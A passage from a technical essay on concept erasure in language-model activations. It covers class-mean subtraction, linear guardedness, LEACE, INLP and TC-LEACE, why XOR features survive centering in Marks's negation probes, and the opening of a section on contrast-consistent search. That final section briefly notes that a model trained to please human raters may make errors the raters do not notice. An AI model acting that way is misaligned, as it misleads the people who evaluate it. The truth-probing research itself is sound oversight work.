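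Step 4 needs new probes because the failure of Marks's original has_not probe would have shown only that one set of weights had stopped working. A new probe can use any direction in the 5,120-dimensional space. Subtracting the two class means closes off all of these directions, even though negation probably affects the activation in several ways. Negated statements are also longer, for example, and the model may represent length separately. The class means contain the average effect of every such difference, so the subtraction removes all of these average effects together.

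### Equal means and linear guardedness

Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the class means. On average, a probe with weights w scores negated statements higher than affirmative ones by w·δ. If δ is zero, every weighted sum of the coordinates has the same average in both classes.

In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues proved that equal means defeat every linear probe, in a precise sense. For activations x and a yes-or-no label z, they showed that these three conditions are equivalent:

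- The two classes have the same mean activation.
- Every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z.
- x linearly guards z, meaning that under any convex loss, no linear predictor of z has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

A loss function sets the penalty for a score, given the example's label. It is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never greater than the average of their losses. Logistic regression, least squares and support vector machines all minimize convex losses. The number of misclassified examples is not a convex loss.

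Equal means and zero covariance go together because of a short identity, which EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a follow-up post from the research group behind the theorem, derives. If a share p of the examples has z = 1, then

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)δ

With balanced classes, the covariance is a quarter of the difference in means, so one is zero exactly when the other is.

The proof that equal means imply guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For example, if the loss is the square of the score, scores of 1 and 3 have an average loss of 5, while their average score, 2, has a loss of 4.

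Take any probe, with weights w and constant b, and replace its scores on the negated statements with their average. By Jensen's inequality, this cannot increase the average loss on those statements. Do the same for the affirmative statements. Since both classes have the same mean activation μ, both averages equal c = w·μ + b. Every statement now has the same score, and the loss is no higher than before. In symbols, with L for the loss,

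E[L(w·x + b, z)] ≥ p·L(c, 1) + (1 − p)·L(c, 0)

The right-hand side is the loss from guessing c every time. So for any probe, some constant guess does at least as well.

If the loss is strictly convex, as the logistic loss is, the two sides are equal only when the probe already gives every example the score c. The best logistic regression probe is therefore a constant. All examples tie, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on the data used for the subtraction, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of how to hide sensitive attributes in medical images.

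Logistic regression also shows why the means must be equal. At the best constant guess, which assigns every example the probability p, the gradient of the average loss with respect to w is −Cov(x, z), or −p(1 − p)δ. Unless δ is zero, moving w slightly along δ lowers the loss below that of the constant guess. As EleutherAI's *diff in means* summarizes the result, neutralizing δ is necessary and sufficient for removing all linearly available information about a binary feature.

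### Guardedness does not limit accuracy

In a small example of the three-direction model from earlier, a has salience 2, b has salience 3, and their product ab has salience 1. With +1 for true and −1 for false, each point has coordinates (2a, 3b, ab) along u_a, u_b and u_ab. The points with b true have mean (0, 3, 0), and those with b false have mean (0, −3, 0). Subtracting each group's mean from its points sets their middle coordinate to zero, leaving four points in a plane.

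| a | b | Before centering on b | After, without the zero coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | (2, 3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| true | false | (2, −3, −1) | (2, −1) |
| false | true | (−2, 3, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| false | false | (−2, −3, 1) | (−2, 1) |

The points with b true are now at two opposite corners of a rectangle, and the points with b false are at the other two, so b forms an XOR pattern. Before, a single coordinate was enough to determine b.

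Logistic regression gives each of the four points a probability of 1/2, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. But a linear rule can classify three of them correctly. One such rule uses the sign of the score s = x₁/2 + x₂ − 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the two remaining coordinates. The score is 1 at (2, 1), −1 at both points where b is false, and −3 at (−2, −1). Only the last point is on the wrong side of zero, so the accuracy is 75%. Because that point's score is so far from zero, it raises the average logistic loss to about 1.00. Logistic regression minimizes this loss, so it predicts the constant 1/2 instead.

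This is why the guarantee covers convex loss and not accuracy. If has_alice and has_alice XOR has_not both remain readable after centering, a procedure that directly minimized the number of errors could reach 75% accuracy on has_not, even if a logistic probe gets only 50%.

Differences in spread can have a similar effect. Suppose both classes follow a bell curve centered on zero along some direction, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 3. Assigning everything above 1.57 to the wider class is right 62% of the time. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, a study that decodes brain scans, notes that a linear classifier can tell two conditions apart by differences in their noise even if their average patterns are identical. As a control, the study subtracted each condition's training-set average and ran the classifier again on what was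 left.

The gap between loss and accuracy can be much wider than in these examples. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a discussion of truth probes that outliers strongly affect a mean but have little effect on a classifier's accuracy. Suppose every "no" example has the value 0 along some direction, while 99% of the "yes" examples have the value 1 and the other 1% have the value −99. Both means are zero, so logistic regression returns a constant. But a threshold of 0.5 classifies 99.5% of a balanced dataset correctly, and the AUROC along that direction is 0.99.

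Roger suggested that it would be better to equalize something like the median. That would deal with this example, but equal medians are not a full guarantee either, as the two bell curves show. Every threshold along a direction is useless only if the two classes have the same distribution along it.

Linear guardedness also doesn't limit what nonlinear probes can recover. In the four-point example, the product x₁x₂ is 2 when b is true and −2 when b is false, so a probe that can multiply two coordinates recovers b perfectly. Centering has changed how the activations encode b without removing the information.

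### Subtraction as a regression residual

Subtracting class means is also a regression, but it predicts each coordinate of the activation from the label, the reverse of what a probe does. With only two possible labels, the best prediction is the class mean, so the residual is x − μ_z, which is what Marks kept.

*Oracle LEACE* adds back the overall mean μ, so that the edit doesn't shift the dataset as a whole:

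x′ = x − μ_z + μ = x + (p − z)δ

With balanced classes, this moves each "yes" example by −δ/2 and each "no" example by +δ/2. The constant μ makes no difference to a probe that can adjust its threshold. EleutherAI proves that, of all edits that leave zero covariance with the label, this one changes the activations least in expected squared distance. It is called "oracle" because it requires the true label of every example, including those in the test set.

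Because the subtraction uses the class labels, it can add information about the class. Suppose a coordinate can only be 0, 1 or 2 and has a mean of 0.9 in one class and 1.2 in the other. Before the subtraction, it is a weak predictor of the class, because all three values occur in both classes. Afterwards, one class has the values −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1, and the other has −1.2, −0.2 and 0.8. The means are now equal, but the classes no longer share any values, so anyone with a list of the six values can identify the class every time.

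EleutherAI saw a comparable effect in preliminary experiments, where deep networks trained from scratch on activations edited this way often extracted the feature better than networks trained on the original activations. The group therefore advises against training deep networks on the edited activations. It considers the method more suitable for editing the activations of a frozen model, which can't adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

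### Erasing a feature without its labels

The method in the 2023 paper by Belrose and colleagues, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), uses labels only while fitting the edit. Afterwards it applies to any activation, labeled or not. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and W = Σ^(−1/2) the whitening matrix, which rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. LEACE whitens the activation, removes its component along the whitened mean difference Wδ, and reverses the whitening:

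r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

Here P is the orthogonal projection onto the line through Wδ. (If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take the place of the inverses.) For a yes-or-no feature, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ·[v·(x − μ)], with v = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The edit moves each activation along δ by an amount computed from the activation itself using the vector v. The division in v makes v·δ equal 1, so the average amount differs by exactly 1 between the classes, and the edit removes the difference δ between their means. In effect, LEACE replaces the true label in *Oracle LEACE* with a linear estimate of it. Because the output depends only on the activation, LEACE cannot add information about the label.

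Any v with v·δ = 1 equalizes the means. The simplest choice, v = δ/|δ|², gives mean projection, which deletes the activation's component along δ. People who steer language models often use it to suppress an unwanted behavior. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that mean projection is the special case of LEACE for activations with zero mean and unit variance in every direction. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the two edits differ.

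In the earlier cat example, "mentions a cat" adds δ = (1, 0) to the activation and "is happy" adds (1, 1). Mean projection deletes the first coordinate, which also removes half of what "happy" adds. LEACE uses the probe vector for "cat", v = (1, −1), to remove what "cat" adds and leave what "happy" adds intact. LEACE makes the smallest expected squared change of any edit of this kind. With balanced features, that change is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for mean projection.

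LEACE can still damage a feature that is correlated with the erased one. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of removing gender from the representations of job applications. This may also make the applicant's profession harder to predict, because some professions are strongly associated with gender. To prevent this, the paper's method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), adds the constraint that the covariance between the activations and a second label y must stay exactly the same. In the notation above, v must satisfy v·Cov(x, y) = 0 as well as v·δ = 1, and SPLINCE takes the v that changes the activations least. No such v exists if Cov(x, y) lies along the same line as δ.

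| Method | How far it moves x along −δ | Needs the label at use |
|---|---|---|
| Class-mean subtraction, with μ added back | z − p | yes |
| Mean projection | the component of x − μ along δ, divided by the length of δ | no |
| LEACE | a rescaled linear estimate of z − p | no |
| SPLINCE | a similar estimate, constrained to protect a second label | no |

The choice between mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE may not matter for newly fitted probes. Holstege and colleagues prove that edits that delete the same direction give identical predictions from a new linear model fitted without a penalty on large weights, provided that the best fit is unique. This is because an invertible linear map connects the outputs of any two such edits, and a new probe can absorb that map into its weights. The choice does matter for penalized probes and for a frozen language model, whose later layers were trained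 on activations in which "happy" adds (1, 1). Marks's data has 5,120 coordinates and 2,400 training texts, so the best fit is not unique and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

### Iterative projection removes more than it needs to

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is older than LEACE and more laborious. It fits a probe, removes the direction of the probe's weights from the activations, and repeats until a new probe fails. This often takes many rounds. The original INLP paper mentions "dozens to hundreds" of directions for a protected attribute, and researchers later took such counts as a sign that a model spreads a feature over many dimensions.

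In the cat example, INLP needs two rounds even though "cat" adds a single vector. The first probe for "cat" learns the weights (1, −1), and deleting that direction leaves only the sum of the two coordinates, which is 1 or 3 for texts with a cat and 0 or 2 for texts without one. The class means still differ, so INLP fits a second probe and deletes the remaining direction, which also erases "happy". Mean projection and LEACE remove "cat" in one step because they delete δ, the direction in which the feature moves the activation. INLP deletes the direction its probe uses to read the feature, which matches δ only in special cases.

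*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It takes two independent Gaussian variables, S and N, and uses the sign of S as the label. If the activation is (S, N), a form of INLP based on least squares stops after one round. If the activation is (S + aN, N) for any nonzero a, the same procedure needs two rounds. Both activations contain the same information, and in both, removing one dimension is enough to make the label unpredictable. In a related simulation with probes trained by gradient descent, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs on the unmixed activations, but took at least two in all 20 runs on each of five mixed versions. The number of rounds therefore depends on the choice of coordinates and can't by itself show how many dimensions a model uses for a feature.

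### Means from a finite sample

The theorem holds for the set of activations used to compute the means. An experiment has at least two sets, the training set and the test set, and the means can't be exactly right for both.

Suppose someone computes the class means from all the texts, subtracts them, and only then makes an 80/20 split within each class. The mean of each class is zero over the whole dataset, so

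0.8 × (training mean) + 0.2 × (test mean) = 0

The test mean is therefore −4 times the training mean in each class, and the same is true of the difference between the class means. The training means will differ slightly by chance, and a probe will use that difference. Whatever the probe's weights, if its average score on the training set is higher for negated statements, its average score on the test set is lower for them by four times as much, so its test accuracy falls below chance. This is the India problem from earlier, with the class means in place of the country.

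The effect can be large when activations have many dimensions. Suppose the activations are independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of 5,120 coordinates, and there are 3,000 texts in two equal classes. If each class is centered using the full dataset before the split, the training means are typically about 1.3σ apart, and the test means are about 5.2σ apart in the opposite direction. A mass-mean probe would then classify about 0.5% of the test texts correctly. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the effect should be weaker, but an accuracy well below 50% for a removed feature is a good reason to check whether the centering was done before the split.

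The remedy is to split the data first and compute the means from the training texts alone. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compares the two orders on brain scans, predicting people's sex after regressing out age and brain size either on the whole dataset or separately within each training fold. Both methods removed the linear effects of the confounds, but regressing within folds gave estimates closer to the performance on new data.

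Splitting the data before subtracting the class means makes the training means exactly equal, so a linear probe cannot fit has_not even with more coordinates than texts. A probe could fit any labels before centering because no training activation was a weighted sum of the others. After centering, the activations in each class add up to zero, so a probe's scores have the same average in both classes and cannot be positive for one class and negative for the other. Logistic regression therefore returns a constant, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test set.

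That 50% follows from the procedure and is not evidence of whether has_not is gone from new texts. He et al. make this point about a common audit of erased data, in which the data's owner trains a linear probe and checks that its AUROC is near 0.5. A valid test needs one set of texts to estimate the means, another to fit a new probe and a third to score it.

Such a test can find a residual signal, because the estimated means are never exact. With n texts in two equal classes and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, the expected squared error in δ is

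4σ²d/n

On new texts, the subtraction leaves this error as a difference between the classes. For d = 5,120 and n = 2,400, the difference is about 2.9σ long, and the best probe along it would be right 93% of the time. This figure is an extreme case because it assumes equal noise in every direction. But the subtraction can add a trace of the label even to activations that had none, because two estimated means always differ a little by chance.

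The residual shrinks slowly because the length of the error falls only as 1/√n. With eight texts per coordinate, it is still about 0.71σ, and the best probe along it would be right 64% of the time. So a readable residual does not prove that the feature occupies further dimensions, and Jin and colleagues treat these as separate questions.

Without regularization, LEACE also overfits when there are fewer texts than coordinates. Its linear estimate of the label is perfect on the texts used for fitting, so it edits those texts' activations exactly as class-mean subtraction would. On new texts the estimate is less accurate, and the edit moves some activations by the wrong amount.

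### When the removed variable is the label itself

Researchers also use regression residuals to test whether a probe relies on a confound, another property that varies with the label. They predict the activations from the confound and fit a new probe to the residuals. If the new probe's accuracy falls to chance, they conclude that the original probe relied on the confound. This inference fails if the confound and the label coincide.

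Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, applied the method to reasoning. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks, and treated each benchmark as representing one type of reasoning:

| Benchmark | Type of reasoning | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | deductive | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge | inductive | 4 |
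| αNLI | abductive | 2 |

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to predict the activations from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. A probe on the residuals scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that the separation between reasoning types was entirely due to format.

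But in this dataset the source benchmark determines the label. The deductive tasks are exactly the LogiQA tasks, and the other two types of reasoning each match one benchmark in the same way. Ordinary least squares with an indicator for each benchmark leaves residuals that average zero within each benchmark, whatever other variables the regression includes. The three classes therefore have equal means, and by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, which also covers more than two classes, the best logistic probe is a constant. (The ridge penalty leaves a small part of the means in place.) The probe would have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B had a clear and useful representation of each type of reasoning.

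Such a result can establish little, as Marks's data shows. All his negated statements come from one dataset and all his affirmative statements from another, so regressing out the source dataset would be the same as centering on has_not. After that, has_not could no longer be decoded with a linear probe, but this would not show that the model had detected only the source of the statements and not the word "not".

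Sahoo and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. They report that a probe for the source also scores 100% and is equivalent to the probe for reasoning type. They concede in their limitations that including the source may remove "genuine signal", and they leave a regression on only option count and response length to future work. The equivalence of the two probes is enough to support their more modest point that the original 100% is not evidence of separate representations of reasoning types. The residuals do not support their claim that no such representation remains after the regression.

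The number of answer options can't account for the whole separation, because the probe was still nearly perfect when the researchers kept only LogiQA and ARC-Challenge, which both have four options. They also report that option count alone predicts the type of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy, but this understates how predictive it is. Only αNLI has two options, so labeling two-option tasks "abductive" and four-option tasks "deductive" is correct for 500 of the 750 tasks, or 66.7%.

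Two other tests in the study don't depend on the regression. In the first, the researchers compared each written answer with short descriptions of the three types of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. In the second, they added the mean difference between two types to the activations during tasks the model had previously got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions, 5 of which did at least as well. Both results fit the view that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But the descriptions were hand-written, and the steering test used at most 15 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

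A regression cannot separate two variables that never vary independently. The proposed regression on option count and response length would not necessarily remove the label, but a probe that still worked afterwards might be detecting differences in vocabulary between the benchmarks. A better test would include several types of reasoning in one format. Sahoo and colleagues suggest probing for subtypes within a single benchmark such as LogiQA, or building new benchmarks in which all three types share the same layout, number of options and vocabulary.

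## What can still be decoded after the means are subtracted

The two XORs that survived Marks's centering run are has_alice XOR has_not and has_not XOR label.

### Why the XOR survives

With has_alice as a and has_not as b, each +1 for true and −1 for false, the three-direction model without noise or a constant is

x = s_a·a·u_a + s_b·b·u_b + s_ab·(ab)·u_ab

Half of the negated statements are Alice's, and so are half of the affirmative ones. Among the negated statements, a averages zero. So does ab, because b is always +1 there. The mean of the negated statements is therefore s_b·u_b, and the mean of the affirmative ones is −s_b·u_b. Subtracting them gives

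x′ = s_a·a·u_a + s_ab·(ab)·u_ab

Only the term for b has gone. A probe along u_ab reads the XOR exactly as it did before.

Errors in the estimated means can't affect this much either. Each side of the XOR is half negated, so subtracting any pair of vectors, right or wrong, moves the average of both sides by the same amount. More generally, for any yes-or-no feature f, centering on has_not changes the difference between the class means of f from δ_f to

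δ_f − r·δ

where δ is the difference between the means of negated and affirmative statements, and r is the share of negated statements when f is true minus the share when f is false. If f is independent of has_not, r is zero and centering leaves the difference alone.

There are two ways to recover has_not. One is to multiply the name by the XOR, as in the earlier four-point example, since a·(ab) = b. If linear probes for the name and the XOR are each right 99% of the time, the product of their predictions is right at least 98% of the time.

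The other is to look at one name at a time. In Alice's texts a is always +1, so

x′ = s_a·u_a + s_ab·b·u_ab

and a linear probe along u_ab reads b directly. In Bob's texts the same probe gives the opposite answer. A single linear probe fitted to both names finds nothing because the two effects cancel, but any accurate XOR probe already classifies has_not within each name once its answers for Alice's texts are reversed.

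### The truth of the unnegated statement

The truth of the unnegated statement, has_not XOR label, unsurprisingly survives centering on has_not because it is independent of has_not. It looks like a derived feature only because the experiment started from has_not and label. Any one of the three features is the XOR of the other two, up to swapping yes and no.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a direction for the truth of a statement, including any "not", without fitting a probe to truth labels. They took four versions of each city statement, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and searched for directions along which the differences between versions vary much more than the activations. In held-out statements at layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7B, the first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them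 by the truth of the unnegated statement, and the third by the presence of "not". This separation of held-out statements is the evidence for the three directions. Their orthogonality adds none, because the method computes eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, which would be orthogonal for any data.

How strong this direction is depends on the layer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows how to compute it from two differences in means:

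t_A = (affirmative true) − (affirmative false)
t_N = (negated true) − (negated false)

The sum t_A + t_N gives a truth direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements. The difference t_A − t_N also separates true from false, but with opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements, so in the three-direction model it lies along the XOR of has_not and label. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that at layer 7 this second direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%, but that by the middle layers the general one explained more. Marks's result comes from layer 14 alone, so the same test at other layers could find a much stronger or weaker signal.

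The survival of has_alice XOR has_not needs more explanation.

### When negation has a different effect for each name

The surviving XOR can be described without the three-direction model. Let δ_A be the mean of Alice's negated statements minus the mean of her affirmative ones, and let δ_B be the same difference for Bob. With balanced names, the overall difference δ is the average of the two. Centering subtracts δ from both, which leaves

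(δ_A − δ_B)/2 in Alice's texts
−(δ_A − δ_B)/2 in Bob's texts

For example, if negation moves the average activation by (3, 1) in Alice's texts and (3, −1) in Bob's, centering removes the shared (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). If negation moved both averages by the same vector, centering would remove the whole shift.

He and colleagues derive a general version that also covers correlated features. They start with an embedding E, an attribute Z to be hidden and a second attribute W. A stratum is the set of examples that share one value of W. The covariance between E and Z splits into a part within the strata and a part between them:

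Cov(E, Z) = (1 − q)·c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of examples with W = 1. Within the strata W = 0 and W = 1, c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between E and Z, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of examples with Z = 1, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean embeddings. The last term is the part of the covariance that exists only because W affects the embedding and also predicts Z.

For the city statements, let W be has_alice and Z be has_not. The two are independent, so ρ₁ = ρ₀ and the last term vanishes. They are also balanced, so q = 1/2. Centering makes the left side zero, which leaves

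c₁ = −c₀

The two covariances, c₀ and c₁, must be equal and opposite. The covariance between the activation and the XOR is proportional to c₁ − c₀, so it is nonzero unless c₀ and c₁ are both zero. When it is nonzero, the guardedness theorem implies that some linear probe for the XOR has a lower loss than a constant guess. That probe could be 60% or 100% accurate, depending on the noise.

LEACE also leaves such a signal in most cases, though it can remove a little more than centering. He and colleagues prove that LEACE removes the covariance within a stratum only if that covariance lies along the direction LEACE deletes. Suppose negation moves Alice's texts by 3 and Bob's by 1 along the same line. Centering subtracts the average, 2, and leaves 1 and −1. LEACE deletes the whole line, so neither shift remains. But LEACE deletes only one direction, so if the two shifts point in different directions,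 some of the signal remains in at least one stratum.

Correlation between W and Z makes the problem worse. If E still carries a linear signal for W, the last term of the decomposition is no longer zero. The total can then be zero only if the covariances within the strata cancel that term, which requires at least one of them to be nonzero. An edit therefore can't make Z linearly unreadable both overall and within each stratum unless it also destroys the linear signal for W.

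He and colleagues give an extreme example in which W and Z are independent fair coin flips and the embedding is the single bit W XOR Z. This bit is independent of Z, so no probe of any kind can predict Z from it, but anyone who also knows W can always work out Z. In Marks's centered activations, has_alice can be read as well as the XOR, so has_not can be recovered without outside information.

### Tests on faces and chest radiographs

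The experiments by He and colleagues show how much can still be decoded after a standard erasure, but they use image models, so they don't show how strong XOR directions are in a language model.

The larger experiment uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". The researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes on embeddings from the image encoders CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. For each pair, they erased one attribute with LEACE and tried to recover it from photographs of people who were not in the training data of either the eraser or the attacker. Their main measure was the conditional AUROC, which compares only photographs with the same value of the other attribute.

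| Attempt to recover the erased attribute | AUROC across the four encoders |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear probe on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network on new people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Stronger of the two when also given the other attribute (conditional AUROC) | 0.860–0.900 |

By the last measure, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original advantage over chance.

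The neural network's performance may not come entirely from XOR signal. It did about as well without the second attribute, so most of its information must have come from the embedding alone. It could have combined the erased attribute's XORs with other readable features, or used differences in spread or shape unrelated to XOR.

The linear attacker could miss a pure XOR signal because it received W as one extra input and had to use the same direction in both strata. A pure XOR signal has opposite signs in the two strata, so any direction that ranks examples correctly in one ranks them backward in the other. With CLIP, the linear attacker reached a conditional AUROC of 0.579. Fitting a separate linear probe in each stratum would have been a more direct test.

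The second experiment uses 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task W is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute Z to be hidden is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

After LEACE, an attacker using embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on radiographs, still reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, down from 0.870 before the erasure. The overall score could suggest that the erasure worked, because an attacker who saw only the embeddings reached 0.804, which is lower than the diagnosis alone achieves.

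The researchers also tested class-mean subtraction, the edit Marks used, in its regression form. The subtraction made the tube easier to detect. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, and the gains across the three encoders ranged from 0.066 to 0.142.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation is a single number, 1 for Alice's texts and −1 for Bob's, and negation has no effect on it. Now let Alice have three quarters of the negated statements and Bob three quarters of the affirmative ones. The class means are 0.5 for negated statements and −0.5 for affirmative ones, and subtracting them gives:

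| | Negated | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bob | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Within each name, the number can now be used to tell whether the statement is negated, which was impossible before. Subtracting the means corrected for an effect of the name as if it were an effect of negation. Marks avoided this by giving each statement and its negation the same name. Someone who centers on has_not in a less balanced dataset could create the leftover signal they want to measure.

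### What stronger removal takes

He et al. propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes the linear signal for Z within each stratum of W. It uses the same whitening and projection as LEACE, but deletes the directions of both within-stratum covariances, c₀ and c₁, instead of the direction of the overall covariance. In the three-direction model, c₀ and c₁ are proportional to s_b·u_b − s_ab·u_ab and s_b·u_b + s_ab·u_ab. Deleting both removes u_b and u_ab, so has_not and its XOR with has_alice are no longer linearly decodable, but has_alice still is.

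TC-LEACE needs labels for both attributes during fitting but not afterwards, and it requires modest compute. Its main drawback is that, when W and Z are correlated, Z remains predictable to the extent that W predicts it. In the radiographs, attackers without the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.857 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.804 after ordinary LEACE.

In return, TC-LEACE leaves the diagnosis much easier to decode than LEACE does. A linear probe for pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original embeddings, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest attackers did about equally well against both methods (0.771 and 0.767). For the faces, the remaining attribute benefited mainly in strongly correlated pairs, and the planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

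TC-LEACE also needs enough examples in every combination of W and Z. Only 170 radiographs show a tube without pneumothorax, which left about 100 for fitting an edit to 768 coordinates. Among patients without pneumothorax, the linear attacker did better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). To separate estimation error from the small sample and the signal LEACE leaves by design, the researchers fitted each eraser on the same embeddings it would edit. The linear attacker then scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two strata after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. A neural network still reached 0.655 after TC-LEACE, so some nonlinear signal remained.

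A simpler edit for the city statements is to subtract four means, one for each combination of name and negation. Every combination then has a mean of zero, so has_alice, has_not and their XOR all become linearly unreadable. But Marks's texts have a third feature, label. With c = +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the activation can contain seven terms:

a, b, c, ab, ac, bc, abc

Subtracting the mean for each of the four combinations of name and negation removes a, b and ab. It leaves c, ac, bc and abc, because those average to zero within each combination. Multiplying c by bc gives b again, so a nonlinear probe could still recover has_not from the truth of the statement and the truth of its unnegated version. Removing all seven terms requires subtracting eight means, one for each combination of a, b and c.

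Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, or cells. The last column of this table shows the typical length of the error in each cell's mean, assuming independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of 5,120 coordinates.

| Features | Cells | Statements per cell, out of 3,000 | Error in each mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 750 | 2.6σ |
| 3 | 8 | 375 | 3.7σ |
| 5 | 32 | 94 | 7.4σ |
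| 8 | 256 | 12 | 21σ |

The errors would be smaller for real activations, but with a dozen statements per cell, the edit may still add more information to new texts than it removes.

More data would not solve the problem completely. With 13 features there are 8,191 possible terms, more than the 5,120 coordinates in the activation. If the terms that were present spanned the whole space, deleting all their directions would delete the activation. One compromise is to regress the activations on only the features and their pairwise products. Eight features would then need 36 terms instead of 255, but XORs of three or more features could survive.

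A simpler reason a removed feature can remain readable is that its class means still differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) estimated the directions that distinguish languages in one set of texts, then deleted them from a language model's activations on a different set. The original probe's accuracy varied widely after the deletion, but a newly trained linear probe identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. The procedure doesn't force the class means to be equal on the second set, so the guardedness theorem doesn't apply, and the languages could remain linearly readable without any XOR.

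### What a surviving XOR shows

If a new logistic probe for has_alice XOR has_not has a lower loss than a constant guess on unseen texts, the guardedness theorem implies that the two XOR classes have different means. If the cells are balanced, the four cell means then do not form a parallelogram, or equivalently, δ_A and δ_B differ. The result therefore supports the conclusion that, at this layer and token, the average effect of negation on the activation depends on the name.

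Whether a removed feature can be decoded depends on the layer, because later computation can make it linearly readable again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a measure of spatial extent from the residual stream. Within one attention block, a linear probe could read the measure nearly as well as without the removal. The experiment doesn't identify what the model rebuilt it from, and an XOR is only one possibility.

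A surviving XOR also doesn't establish that the model computes XOR. Suppose it computes only AND, with a direction u that is active for negated statements from Alice and for nothing else. Written as 1 for true and 0 for false, AND is

(1 + a + b + ab)/4

With a and b (has_not) coded as ±1, AND along u equals (1 + a + b + ab)/4. Subtracting the has_not class means removes the constant and the b term, which leaves (a + ab)/4. A linear probe can multiply this by 4 and subtract a, which it reads from u_a, to get ab, the XOR up to sign. So a model that computes only AND would give Marks's result, including an XOR that can still be decoded after centering.

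OR, written the same way, is (3 + a + b − ab)/4 and has the same effect. Of the 16 possible functions of two features, ten have an ab term, including XOR and its negation. The other six are the two constants, a, b, and the negations of a and b.

Measuring the four cell means more precisely wouldn't settle which function the model computes. Any four points can be written as a constant plus vectors multiplied by a, b and either a XOR b or a AND b. Both descriptions fit the points perfectly, but with different vectors for a and b. Choosing between them requires an added assumption, such as that the directions are perpendicular, or evidence about how the model produces the activation. Making that choice still wouldn't show whether the model uses the direction.

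| Observed pattern | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| A logistic probe for has_not is at chance on the texts used for centering | The subtraction worked as intended; this follows from the procedure |
| A probe reads has_not XOR label after centering | The activation distinguishes correct city–country pairs from incorrect ones |
| A probe reads has_alice XOR has_not on new texts, well above the 75% baseline | At this layer and token, the effect of negation depends on the name |
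| A neural network reads has_not after centering, but a linear probe can't | Information about negation remains in some nonlinear form, which need not be an XOR |
| The XOR is at chance after subtraction of all four cell means | The subtraction worked as intended; XORs with a third feature may remain |

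## Mean subtraction in the search for a truth direction

Marks's experiment came from an argument about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a truth direction in a language model without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) because human labels can be wrong. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors the raters don't notice. A probe trained on the raters' labels could pick up the same errors.

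CCS relies on subtracting class means, and the signal it looks for is one of the XORs that survive the subtraction.

### From contrast pairs to a probe

The method has five steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ only in the answer at the end, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activation at the last token of each text.
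3. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and the mean of all the "No" activations from each "No" activation.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, by minimizing a loss that contains no labels.
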